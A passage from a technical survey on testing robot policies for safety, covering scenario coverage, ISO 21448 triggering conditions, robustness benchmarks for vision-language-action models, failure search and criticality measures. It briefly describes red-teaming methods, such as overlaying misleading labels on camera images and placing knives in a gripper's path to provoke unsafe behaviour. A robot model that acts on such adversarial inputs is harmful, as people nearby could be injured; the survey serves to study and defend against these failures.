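The kettle scenario from the first section shows how the meanings of coverage differ. A hand approaches at 0.2–1.5 m/s from a distance of 10–60 cm. A tester who tries every combination of speed and distance, in steps of 0.1 m/s and 5 cm, will run 14 × 11 = 154 tests and can report full coverage of the grid. Some dangerous cases may still lie between the steps. The tester may also run a dangerous case and fail to recognise it, for instance if the simulator records contact between the hand and the kettle but not water splashing over the rim. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tester who measures only the time to a collision straight ahead and so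 misses collisions from the side.

Even if the tester avoids both problems and finds every dangerous pair of speed and distance, achieving full coverage in the second sense, the test can still miss weaknesses because the space is too simple. The scenario doesn't include a glass kettle that the policy fails to see, or a hand that stops halfway and then moves again. The moving hands in LIBERO-Safety have the same limitation because they follow fixed paths.

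Full coverage in the third sense doesn't require full coverage in the first, either. A dozen well-chosen tests might expose every serious weakness of a policy while covering very few of the 1.2 million cells, but nobody would know that the tests had exposed them all. An evaluator can therefore report the first kind of coverage as a number, but must argue separately that the list of conditions is the right one.

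### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Part of that argument can come from statistics. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat the question as a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a football fan must buy to complete a sticker album when some stickers are rarer than others. Their method has four steps:

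1. Sort recorded driving into scenario types and count how often each occurs.
2. Add an imaginary, unseen type with a chosen frequency *p*, and scale the other frequencies down so that they still add up to one.
3. Simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type, including the imaginary one, has turned up, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws by which 95% of the simulated collections are complete.

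If the real data contain more scenarios than this and no new type has appeared, the developer can stop collecting, because any type still missing is probably rarer than *p*.

| Frequency of the imaginary type | Draws needed if the known types are fairly common | Draws needed if some known types are about as rare as 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 46,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 48,000 |

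The middle column follows from the chance of missing a type of frequency *p* in *S* independent draws. That chance is (1 − *p*)ˢ, which falls below 5% when *S* is about 3/*p*. The figures in the right-hand column are higher because the simulation also requires every rare known type to appear. Three of the four sets of frequencies that Hauer and colleagues used are invented, so the results in both columns illustrate the method rather than measure traffic.

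For a household robot, each draw could be a request from a user. A hundred homes making 40 requests a day would supply 30,000 in about a week. But requests from one home are not independent, since a family that asks for the dishwasher to be loaded on Monday will probably ask again on Tuesday. Hauer and colleagues similarly warn against collecting motorway data on a single straight 10 km stretch. A week in a hundred homes might miss Christmas, the arrival of a new baby, and homes with less common pets, such as parrots.

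The method puts an upper limit on how common any one unseen type can be, but it doesn't count the unseen types, and their frequencies can add up. Suppose there are 100 unusual kinds of request, each of which comes up once in 100,000. After 30,000 independent requests, about 26 kinds will have appeared, 22 of them exactly once, and 74 will remain unseen. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the combined frequency of unseen types, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations, which here is 22/30,000, or about one request in 1,350. At that rate, one household would make an unfamiliar kind of request roughly once a month, and a million robots would receive nearly 30,000 such requests a day.

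All of these estimates depend on how finely the types are divided. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to sort the highD traffic into catalogues of different sizes, then applied Hauer and colleagues' method to them. A larger catalogue contains more rare categories, so it takes more data to complete, as Rossberg (2026) also notes. But in a smaller catalogue, each category mixes different situations. "Carrying a drink" will soon appear in a robot's logs, while "carrying a hot drink past a crawling child" may take months to appear. An evaluator can produce a complete list by using vague categories, so the report should include the categories themselves.

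### RoboVAST's 5,480 variants

*ROBOVAST* (Pasch, Wiest et al., 2026) describes a framework in which the tester specifies what may vary in the robot, the surroundings and the task, and the software generates scenarios in a fixed order. For example, it might create a floor plan, then choose a route the robot can travel, then place obstacles along that route. If the obstacles don't fit, the software rejects the scenario and doesn't count it as a robot failure. A kitchen version could place the furniture first, then the objects, then a person, and choose the instruction last.

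They tested it on a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot that runs conventional navigation software, not a foundation model. They ran 5,480 scenario variants on five indoor maps 20 times each, for a total of over 100,000 runs. The runs covered 1,800 hours of simulated operation and 1,873 km of travel, and took about seven hours on a cluster with up to 1,920 processors.

| Part of the campaign | Variants | What counts as a failure | Successful runs | Share of failures from variants that failed every run |
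|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1,816 | Straying too far from the planned path | 98.1% | 35% |
| Robustness to poor sensor data | 1,792 | Accumulated error in the robot's estimate of its position above 0.3 m | 82.8% | 33% |
| Safety | 1,872 | Coming too close to an obstacle | 61.2% | 94% |

The last column shows why repeated runs are useful. In the robustness tests, two thirds of the failures came from variants that sometimes succeeded, so a single run could easily have given the wrong impression. The safety failures were nearly all systematic. They occurred with many obstacles or with one that appeared in the robot's path, and running such a variant again produced the same result. A tester with a fixed budget might therefore learn more about safety from new variants than from 20 runs of each old one. Twenty runs are enough to separate a variant that usually fails from one that usually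 succeeds, but too few to reliably detect rare failures, since a variant that fails 5% of the time will pass all 20 runs in 36% of cases.

The 61.2% figure needs careful interpretation because many of the failures may be narrow passes rather than collisions. The safety criterion adds up the robot's radius, its 5 cm stopping distance and the distance from the obstacle's centre to its corner. If the software measures from centre to centre, a robot that passes the flat side of an 80 cm cube with 20 cm of clearance fails the test. The rates also exclude runs in which the robot failed to start, which Pasch and colleagues regard as unrelated to the navigation software. If every safety variant ran 20 times, the exclusions removed about 31% of the safety runs.

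Pasch and colleagues mapped where failed runs ended and found that, in all three parts of the campaign, failures clustered at corners, in doorways and near walls. Few runs failed in open areas or straight corridors, even where many successful routes passed through them. Testing on a single open map would have missed most of these failures, which is a good reason to make layout an explicit part of the domain.

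Pasch and colleagues define coverage as the number of scenarios generated divided by the number of valid ones, but they do not report a value for the campaign. Quantities such as an obstacle's position vary continuously, so the number of valid scenarios is infinite until someone divides their ranges into discrete steps. Pasch and colleagues leave pairwise testing and robots that handle objects to future work.

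### Can an open-ended robot have a domain?

All of this assumes that someone can write down the robot's operational design domain (ODD). A sceptic might reply that a general-purpose robot is useful because its owner can ask for anything, in any words, without anyone having listed the tasks in advance. π0.7, for example, has operated an air fryer without having trained on that task. On this view, a list of 20 tasks would not describe the product being sold. Even for cars, whose task never changes, Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines an ODD completely.

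Developers can respond by restricting what the robot may do. According to the same review, this is the most common approach for highly automated vehicles now on the road. A robot maker could sell a machine that performs 20 listed tasks and declines everything else, then add tasks as the evidence grows. Customers would get less than they were promised, at least at first, but the evaluator would have a defined set of tasks to test.

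In the 12-cell kitchen example, excluding children removes three cells and raises coverage from 75% to 89% without any new tests. This is legitimate only if the robot stops when a child comes in, so the evaluator has to replace the missing cells with tests of that reaction. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions the system meets once it is in use. Children remain in the target operational domain even if the maker edits them out of the ODD, because they will still walk into kitchens.

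The list of tasks also needs enforcing. Matching a request against 20 permitted tasks is easier than judging whether it is dangerous, which models tested on LIBERO-Safety's refusal suite often failed to do. However, almost any list would include "put this away", which covers both a clean plate and a bottle of bleach that belongs out of a toddler's reach. Restricting the tasks therefore doesn't help much unless the domain also restricts the objects and places.

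Alternatively, the evaluator can sample from what people really ask. With usage logs, the evaluator can draw 3,000 requests at random without first describing the whole domain. Common requests then appear in proportion to how often people make them, which neither pairwise testing nor the tag-based formula achieves. To know what the logs contain, the evaluator still has to sort them. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) does this for driving, using a small model that labels recordings against a fixed list of 95 types of conflict. People first labelled a small sample of scenes. A larger vision-language model was trained on those labels and then labelled many more scenes, which were used to train the small model. A similar tool for homes would inherit the larger model's mistakes, and vision-language models were poor at recognising contact in TouchSafeBench.

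Christensen and colleagues go further and build the domain itself from recorded data. Each recorded condition *i* gives any new condition *x* a score α*ᵢ*(*x*) between 0 and 1, which is higher the more alike the two are. The scores combine as

α(*x*) = 1 − Π (1 − α*ᵢ*(*x*)),

and *x* is inside the domain if α(*x*) reaches a set threshold. With scores of 0.5 and 0.4 from two nearby records, for example, α is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The method can pick up relations between conditions that an expert might not think to write down. Christensen and colleagues tested it on artificial data and an aviation problem, where the conditions are numbers such as altitude. It is much less obvious how to measure the distance between "tidy up" and "get rid of that". Repeated records do not change the shape of the domain either, so the evaluator still has to count exposure separately.

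A new robot has no request logs. The company 1X plans to have human operators steer its NEO robot at first, which could supply some, though people may ask a human operator for different things than they would ask a machine. Requests will also change as owners learn what the robot can do. Random sampling is poor at finding rare dangers, because a random sample of 3,000 requests has a 74% chance of missing a danger that comes up once in 10,000.

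The sceptic is right about a robot sold to do anything in any home, because no set of tests could support such a broad claim. The objection is much weaker when the robot has a stated list of uses and its maker keeps records of what happens. The maker should also record the requests the robot declined, because these show what owners will want it to do, or try to make it do, when the list is next extended.

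## Finding the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour

A robot can hurt someone even inside its operational design domain (ODD), so the evaluator has to find the conditions in which its policy misbehaves. ISO 21448 organises that search around a chain of causes from a weakness in the system to an injury.

### From a weakness to an injury

A triggering condition can turn a functional insufficiency into hazardous behaviour, but that behaviour causes harm only if someone is exposed to it and can't avoid it. Both examples below are invented.

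| Link | Automated car | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The vision software relies on contrast to pick out a lorry | The policy often fails to pick out clear glass |
| Triggering condition | A white trailer crosses the road under a bright sky | A wine glass stands on a polished steel counter, between the gripper and a plate |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake | The arm sweeps into the glass at 0.5 m/s |
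| Exposure | People are sitting in the car | Someone's hand rests on the counter, 10 cm beyond the glass |
| No escape | The passengers have no time to intervene | The glass reaches the hand 0.2 s later, before the person can react |
| Harm | Crash injuries | A cut hand |

A developer can interrupt the sequence of events that leads to harm at any step. The developer could add a depth sensor that detects glass, exclude glassware from the robot's operational design domain (ODD), slow the arm down, or stop it whenever a hand is on the counter.

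In this example the hand is not part of the trigger, because the arm would hit the glass anyway. But a hand could hide the glass from the wrist camera, making a collision more likely. The hand would then be both part of the trigger and the exposure. If an evaluator then measured the collision rate at empty counters and multiplied it by the share of time that hands are present, they would underestimate the risk.

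*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes tests in which a video-generating model predicted what Google's robot policies would do in edited pictures of a workspace. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot moved its gripper to the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the laptop on a pair of scissors. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with physical props and saw the same behaviour.

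The laptop case may involve a different kind of weakness from the missed wine glass. Patel and colleagues note that ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies of specification as well as of performance. If the robot saw the scissors but nobody had required it to clear a laptop before closing it, better vision would not help.

### The four areas

The standard numbers its four groups of scenarios as areas 1 to 4. With the wine glass as the example, they might look like this:

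| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: an opaque mug on a wooden counter | Area 4: a mug on a patterned tablecloth, which nobody has tried |
| Hazardous | Area 2: a clear glass on polished steel | Area 3: a clear glass in front of a window, which nobody has tried |

The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3, but finding a trigger only moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2. The robot is no safer until the developer fixes the weakness or narrows the ODD in a way the robot can enforce.

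### Starting from the hazards

A conventional hazard analysis goes through a fixed list of functions, but a robot that accepts any instruction has no such list. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the instruction and uses a language model to identify the hazards.

Given the instruction to deliver hot soup while a child is playing, the software first picks out the main elements, such as "child" and "delivery". It then looks up their physical attributes in a set of expert-written rules. For example, a child moves sideways suddenly and unpredictably, and a delivery has to stay steady. The language model then generates ways that up to three of these factors could combine to cause harm. In this case, if the child darts in front of the robot and the robot makes an emergency stop, the soup spills and scalds the child.

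In a second stage, the software retrieves relevant passages from standards such as ISO 13482, adds the robot's physical limits, and writes a safety requirement. In the soup example, the requirement limits how hard the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazards this way. Three reviewers scored a sample of 108 scenarios from ARGOS and two simpler methods, without knowing which method had produced each one. For uncovering rare risks, they gave ARGOS 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for the same language model without the attributes and 5.3 for a version told to reason step by step. The reviewers found the step-by-step version repetitive. For one delivery of hot water, it gave six variations on slipping.

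An AI judge gave ARGOS 8.6 on the same measure and preferred the step-by-step version to the plain one, so the judge's scores are a poor substitute for the reviewers'. Only the AI judge scored the finished requirements. The attributes raised its average score from 7.4 to 7.9, and adding the text of the standards raised it only to 8.0.

These tests did not involve a robot. The scores measure how plausible and useful the descriptions are, and nobody checked them against real accidents. A hazard analysis can identify spilled soup near a child as a hazard that deserves attention, but it can't show whether or when a particular policy spills soup. To find that out, an evaluator has to measure the policy's weaknesses.

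### Measuring what upsets a policy

The usual method is to take tasks a policy does well, change one condition and count how many more it fails. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten models and seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for three of them.

| Condition changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Position or angle of the external camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
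| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Extra objects, or the target moved | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Some of the changes are large, such as moving the camera to up to twice its usual distance. Others are small enough to result from someone bumping the tripod, such as a turn of 2–10°. From this study, Fei and colleagues built a benchmark of 10,030 tasks, and the best model without extra training succeeded on 69.6% of them. A year later, *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for the model ABot-M0, also without extra training, compared with 96.8% on the standard LIBERO tasks, a narrower but still wide gap.

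The fairly small effect of rewording is not reassuring, because the models had largely learned which movement goes with which scene. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one suite of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to continue the original task. A policy like this may also ignore a warning that the handle is hot.

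In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to LIBERO itself, whose test tasks are the same as its training tasks except for tiny shifts in object positions. They varied the objects, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task and the surroundings, with 50 episodes per task. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all score above 90% on the original tasks. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the target had moved by more than 0.2 simulator length units, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4.

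The way the models failed is more informative than the rates. When the salad dressing was removed, a robot told to fetch it closed its gripper where the bottle had been. When a tin of soup was put there instead, the robot took the soup. A robot that fails this way in a kitchen could pick up a bottle of drain cleaner if someone had left it where the salad dressing used to be.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is the most thorough successor so far. It applies 22 disturbances at three strengths to 40 tasks and pairs every disturbed run with an undisturbed run of the same task from the same random seed. Besides the images and the wording, it disturbs the robot's sense of its own position and the commands sent to the motors. Across 93,800 runs with seven models, success rates fell from 79–97% without disturbances to 40–63% with them. The next table shows how much of its normal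 success rate a model kept.

| Disturbance | Average of seven models | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the view blocked | 33% | 23% | 44% |
| Errors in the reported gripper position | 39% | 29% | 51% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2% | 69% |
| Delayed commands | 48% | 42% | 59% |
| Distracting text in the instruction | 49% | 0.4% | 72% |

A blocked view worsens every model's performance, so it belongs on any robot's list of likely triggers. Motion blur and distracting text severely reduce some models' success rates but leave others with about two thirds of their normal success, so a list made for one policy can't simply be reused for another. The strength of the disturbance also matters. Under mild blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate, but under strong blur it kept only 0.5%.

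Text in the scene can also trigger unsafe behaviour. *VLA-RISK*, a benchmark of 296 scenarios, overlays misleading labels on the camera image, such as "open" on a drawer that the robot should close. It also includes impossible instructions, such as pouring a bottle upward, and these instruction attacks succeeded 64% of the time. Real kitchens contain a lot of printed text, but little of it contradicts the task so directly.

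All of these benchmarks count failed tasks, but a failure can be harmless, as when a robot closes its gripper on air. Counting failures can also miss unsafe behaviour. In LIBERO-Safety, rearranging the objects more than doubled π0.5's collision rate while its success rate barely changed. An evaluator can reuse the benchmarks' disturbances but should score the runs with safety measures such as contact force or spills.

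### Searching for failures automatically

Changing conditions according to a fixed plan wastes many tests on scenes that the policy handles easily. A search uses the results so far to choose the next scene. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, tested this on the simple task of picking up one of seven objects in a simulator. After each test, their software retrains a small model that predicts which scenes will fail. One version gives every candidate scene the score

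α × (predicted probability of failure) + (1 − α) × (distance from scenes already tested),

where the distance is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α grows from near 0 to 0.85 as the tests go on, so the search explores widely at first and later concentrates on scenes that seem likely to fail. The table compares random testing with the best version of the search for each model, averaged over ten repeats.

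| Model | Failures in 200 random tests | Failures in 200 guided tests | Guided tests per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 71 | 131 | 1.5 |
| EO-1 | 73 | 120 | 1.7 |
| π0 | 108 | 147 | 1.4 |
| OpenVLA | 191 | 195 | 1.0 |

For GR00T, the search found nearly twice as many failures as random testing, but the share of possible object positions that the failed runs passed through rose only from 78% to 83%. Many of the extra failures therefore probably repeated weaknesses that random testing had already exposed. Choosing scenes only because they differed from earlier ones found hardly more failures than choosing at random. Kanwal and colleagues describe GR00T's success rate as dropping from 64.4% to 34.7%, but the policy was the same in both cases, and the lower figure is its success rate on the scenes that the search picked.

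A failure here means only that the robot did not lift the object. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, search for unsafe behaviour directly. They take an ordinary LIBERO task and add one risky object, such as a knife or something fragile. The method has four steps:

1. Record the robot doing the task safely, and mark where the gripper travels, grasps and shakes.
2. Put the risky object in one of those places, leaving the task possible.
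3. Run the policy. If nothing unsafe happens, move the object about 1 cm towards the nearest point of the gripper's path, or towards the place where it grasped.
4. Repeat up to ten times.

The search produced the intended unsafe behaviour in 64.9% of trials for OpenVLA, 90.5% for OpenVLA-OFT and 95.5% for π0.5. OpenVLA-OFT completes far more of the ordinary tasks than OpenVLA. The more capable models had higher unsafe rates because less capable ones more often fail before they reach the danger.

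The 95.5% seems to count a trial if the robot misbehaved in any of its rounds. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the finished scenes on π0.5, the robot misbehaved in 59% of single runs, and in at least one of five runs 88% of the time. Such triggers therefore make unsafe behaviour more likely but not certain. The single-run rate was already 57% before the adjustments, so for this model most of the effect came from the first placement, and the later rounds mainly gave the robot more chances to misbehave.

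They also tested it on real Franka arms running π0 and π0.5, which succeeded more than 90% of the time on three simple tasks. When a knife lay on the cup the robot was supposed to pick up, the robot grasped the knife. This clearly demonstrates a hazard, but it doesn't measure how often people leave knives on cups. It also doesn't reveal a subtle weakness, because any policy that never learned to avoid objects would fail when one is moved into the gripper's path.

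Other researchers try to reduce the number of expensive tests. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) sets out to rank factors such as lighting and distracting objects by how much they will reduce a policy's performance, without running the robot in the changed conditions. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses results from a cheaper stand-in to choose tests for the target system. In its robot-arm experiment, the stand-in and the target were both simulators that differed in appearance.

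### Edge cases for a mobile robot

A search returns scenes, but ISO 21448 calls for triggering conditions that an engineer can understand and act on. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) presents a framework intended to derive such conditions from scenes. The robot is a simulated vehicle that must visit numbered tiles around a circular room in order, without hitting obstacles. It steers using a learned policy and a lidar with seven beams, none of which points backwards.

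One language model, running on a laptop, proposes layouts and describes each in words. A second model criticises them, and the first revises them. The simulator then runs each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, has more than 24 collisions in total or reaches less than 75% of the tiles on average, the software prompts for similar layouts. Otherwise, it prompts for something new.

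Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with two random sets of the same size, using 25,600 runs per method. The robot succeeded in about 80% of runs in the random layouts. In the generated layouts, it succeeded less often and had more collisions. The generated layouts covered less of the room because the language model tended to use circles, walls and T-junctions and usually specified the maximum number of obstacles. Some had more than the ten obstacles that the rules allowed, so failures in those layouts lie outside the intended domain.

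They then grouped the worst layouts by their descriptions and filled in a table of causes:

| Layout | Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense cluster of obstacles near the start | Too complex a space to search | Planner gets stuck or oscillates | Robot runs out of time |
| Obstacles block access to a tile | Robot has to reverse | No lidar facing backwards | Collisions |

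The explanation in the lower row is convincing because it is easy to check that the robot has no sensor at the back. The explanation in the upper row is more of a guess. It attributes the failures to a planner, but a single learned policy controls this robot. The researchers also kept no logs of what the robot did before each failure, because the files were too large. In training, all the movable obstacles were the smallest size, while those in the tests were up to three times as large. Unfamiliar obstacles could therefore explain the failures just as well as a crowded start.

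The descriptions can also be misleading. Two of the worst layouts had a cluster of obstacles near the start. One was a refined version of the other, with fewer obstacles there, supposedly to make success more reliable. Collisions fell from 144 to 89 over the 50 runs, but timeouts rose from 2 to 15 and successes fell from 43 to 28.

### Triggers without a known cause

In a conventional automated car, separate programs detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. If the car fails to brake for a white trailer, engineers can look at the detector's output for that moment. If the detector missed the trailer, they can test it on thousands of pictures of pale trailers without driving the car, and test a fix the same way.

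A vision-language-action model turns images into motion without producing a list of the objects in the scene. If its arm hits a wine glass, the record shows only the images, the commands and the broken glass. The model may have failed to detect the glass, misjudged its distance, or repeated a movement it learned on empty counters, but the evaluator can't tell from the record which of these triggered the collision.

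The definition that Hodge and colleagues use makes this plain. They call a scenario θ a triggering condition if the safety margin *g* falls below zero at any time during the run:

TC(θ) = 1 if *g*(*t*) < 0 for some *t* between 0 and *T*, and 0 otherwise.

By this definition, the trigger is the entire scene, including the colour of the walls. The definition doesn't identify which details matter, so the evaluator can't tell which other scenes are dangerous or whether a repair has dealt with the cause.

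Two results for OpenVLA-OFT seem to conflict. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, it performed about as well on one suite of tasks without an instruction as with one. In LIBERO-MOR, the mildest distracting text reduced its success almost to zero, which should not happen if the model ignores language altogether. Perhaps unfamiliar text disturbs the network in a way that a blank does not, or the two teams used different versions of the model. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the success rates alone.

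### Twin scenes that differ in one factor

Evaluators can narrow down the cause by running pairs of scenes that are identical except for one detail. HazardArena's safe and unsafe twins use this idea to separate danger from incompetence, and LIBERO-MOR's linked runs apply it to robustness. For the wine glass, two changes would separate three possible explanations:

| Explanation | An opaque mug replaces the glass | A matt cloth covers the steel |
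|---|---|---|
| The policy misses clear glass on any surface | Collisions stop | Collisions continue |
| The policy loses clear glass only against reflections | Collisions stop | Collisions stop |
| The policy repeats a learned path, whatever is in the way | Collisions continue | Collisions continue |

What happened with the salad dressing is a reason to take the last explanation seriously. It would also be the most worrying one, because the robot would then hit mugs, bottles and hands as readily as glasses.

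Removing one input at a time can also show which inputs a model depends on. Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera and left the wrist camera on, and three models still succeeded in 43–67% of episodes. With both cameras blacked out, they almost never succeeded. This explains why dim or coloured light did little harm to models with a wrist camera, whose close view changes less. A maker can also use this result to decide which camera to protect from steam and grease.

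The most obvious limit of twins is that each scene needs many runs. If a change cuts the collision rate from 20% to 5%, the evaluator needs about 75 runs of each twin for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. LIBERO-MOR has five runs per task at each strength, which is plenty for an average over 40 tasks but far too few to diagnose one scene.

It is also hard to change only one condition at a time. Replacing a wine glass with a mug adds weight and changes the shadow, and covering the counter with a cloth changes its colour as well as its shine. A simulator can change the shine alone, but it may render glass and reflections poorly, and the test depends on both.

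Factors can also interact. If two disturbances acted independently, each would multiply the success rate by its own factor whether or not the other was present. For OpenVLA-OFT, moving the camera leaves 59.7% and changing the starting pose leaves 37.2%, from a normal 97.1%, so both together should leave about

59.7 × 37.2 / 97.1 = 22.9%.

Fei and colleagues tested pairs of disturbances with this model, using 2,000 runs per pair, and consistently found lower success rates than would be expected if the disturbances had independent effects. A glass might therefore be safe on steel and safe in dim light, but not on steel in dim light. Testing all combinations of five factors with two settings each takes 32 scenes, or 2,400 runs at 75 runs per scene. At two minutes per run, that is 80 hours on a real robot for one suspected trigger.

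Even a complete set of twins covers only the factors that somebody thought to change, so it reveals little about area 3. It also describes the cause in terms of the scene, without identifying the weakness inside the network. Examining the network's internal signals may help. Zhang and colleagues trained a small monitor on these signals in VLAs during safe and unsafe runs, and it reduced unsafe behaviour in their scenes by up to 59.5%, so the signals evidently contain some warning of trouble. But a monitor trained on knives and fragile objects that a search placed may miss other dangers, and it can predict a collision without explaining why it happens.

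Developers can sometimes repair a weakness without knowing its cause. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The extra training and the test used the same kinds of variation, so the model might still fail with other camera problems, such as a smeared lens. Retraining can also create new weaknesses, because the same network controls the robot whether it is near glasses, kettles or hands. Developers therefore have to retest every trigger on their list after each update, including those that earlier versions passed.

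## Choosing hard test cases

Evaluators who retest a policy after every update need a fixed set of test cases. If nearly all the cases are easy, a good version and a slightly worse one will get the same score, so the set needs plenty of hard ones. Evaluators also need a definition of "hard" that doesn't depend on the version under test. Automated driving engineers start from criticality measures, which estimate how close a situation is to harm.

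### Time to collision and required braking

Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, define time to collision (TTC) as the time until two road users meet if they move as a motion model predicts, or infinity if they never meet. For a car that is a distance *d* behind another and closing at a constant speed Δ*v*,

TTC = *d* / Δ*v*.

Required deceleration is the gentlest steady braking that still prevents the collision. If the car in front holds its speed,

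*a* = Δ*v*² / (2*d*) = Δ*v* / (2 × TTC).

The first row below is the concrete motorway cut-in from the first section. The other two come from the same logical scenario.

| Closing speed | Gap | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 15 m | 2.7 s | 1.0 m/s² |
| 40 km/h | 30 m | 2.7 s | 2.1 m/s² |
| 40 km/h | 5 m | 0.45 s | 12.3 m/s² |

The first two cases have the same time to collision, but the second needs twice the braking. The third needs harder braking than ordinary tyres can provide, even on a dry road. These figures assume that the driver brakes at once. A driver who takes a second to react in the first case has 9.4 m left and must brake at 1.6 m/s².

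Time to collision works well when one car follows another, but much less well at junctions. Two cars on crossing paths rarely have the same predicted position at the same moment, so the measure is often infinite even for a near miss. Westhofen and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together. Alternatives include the smallest distance that will separate the two cars, and post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a shared area and the other entering it. Both would suit a robot. If a hand enters a space a tenth of a second after a kettle has left it, the post-encroachment time is a tenth of a second, even though the time to contact may have been infinite throughout.

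### Stopping distance and energy for a robot arm

Factories already use a measure of clearance for robots that work near people. The protective separation distance is the room a robot needs to stop before it reaches someone who is approaching. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moved the formulas for it from ISO/TS 15066 into a binding annex. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) adds up these terms:

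*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*.

*v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, *T*ᵣ is the robot's reaction time, and *T*ₛ and *S*ₛ are its braking time and distance. *C* allows for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, and *Z* covers measurement errors. The paper's values for a small industrial arm are *v*ₕ = 0.8 m/s, *v*ᵣ = 0.3 m/s, *T*ᵣ = 0.08 s, *T*ₛ = 0.15 s and *C* + *Z* = 12 cm. If the arm slows at a steady rate, *S* is about 35 cm.

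The result depends heavily on assumptions about the person. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that ISO 13855 fixes the speed of a reaching hand at 2 m/s. At that speed, the distance would rise to 63 cm. A kitchen robot can't hand someone a cup while staying 63 cm away from them. For such a robot, the distance is useful for grading how demanding a situation is, but not as a pass mark.

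The separation required between a robot and a person depends partly on the state of the robot. In a worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), it rises from 1.90 m to 2.86 m when the robot reacts 60 ms later, brakes at only 1.2 m/s² and locates the person less precisely. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase, so an evaluator should measure braking with the heaviest load the robot may carry.

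*FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reaction time of a vision-language-action model (VLA) depends on when an event happens within the robot's cycle of computing and moving. If the robot computes its next action chunk while carrying out the current one, the reaction time is uniformly distributed between the computing time and the computing time plus the duration of the commands it executes from each chunk.

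Suppose that a gripper moves at 0.5 m/s, and someone puts a hand down in its path and leaves it there. The model takes 0.1 s to compute a chunk and executes 0.5 s of each one, so the delay ρ is between 0.1 and 0.6 s. Once the policy reacts, the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s². It travels

0.5ρ + 0.5² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.5ρ + 0.05 m

before it stops, which is between 10 and 35 cm. The whole stop takes 0.3–0.8 s. Because the arm covers less ground while it slows down, it avoids the hand if the time to contact is more than ρ + 0.1 s.

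If the hand lands 20 cm away, the time to contact is 0.4 s, and the arm stops in time only if the delay is below 0.3 s. The robot therefore hits the hand in 60% of runs of the same scene, even if the policy always detects the hand. A single run would end in either a clean pass or a collision at up to full speed.

The settings that control this cycle can matter as much as the model. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had versions of π0.5 pick cubes off a moving belt. When the robot carried out 30 commands a second instead of 20, one version's success rate rose from 13% to 93%, with 15 trials at each setting. Looking at the scene more often did not always help, because one version barely moved at the start of each chunk and stalled when the chunks were short. Li and colleagues recommend evaluating these settings together with the policy.

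A simulator that pauses while the model computes removes part of the delay. The benchmark in *Reflex* (2026) puts it back by measuring how long the model takes on real hardware and making the simulated robot wait accordingly.

Energy at contact estimates how bad a collision would be. For a robot with effective mass *m*ᵣ, a body part with effective mass *m*ₕ and a contact speed *v*, the energy that the contact has to absorb is

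*E* = ½μ*v*², where μ = 1 / (1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ).

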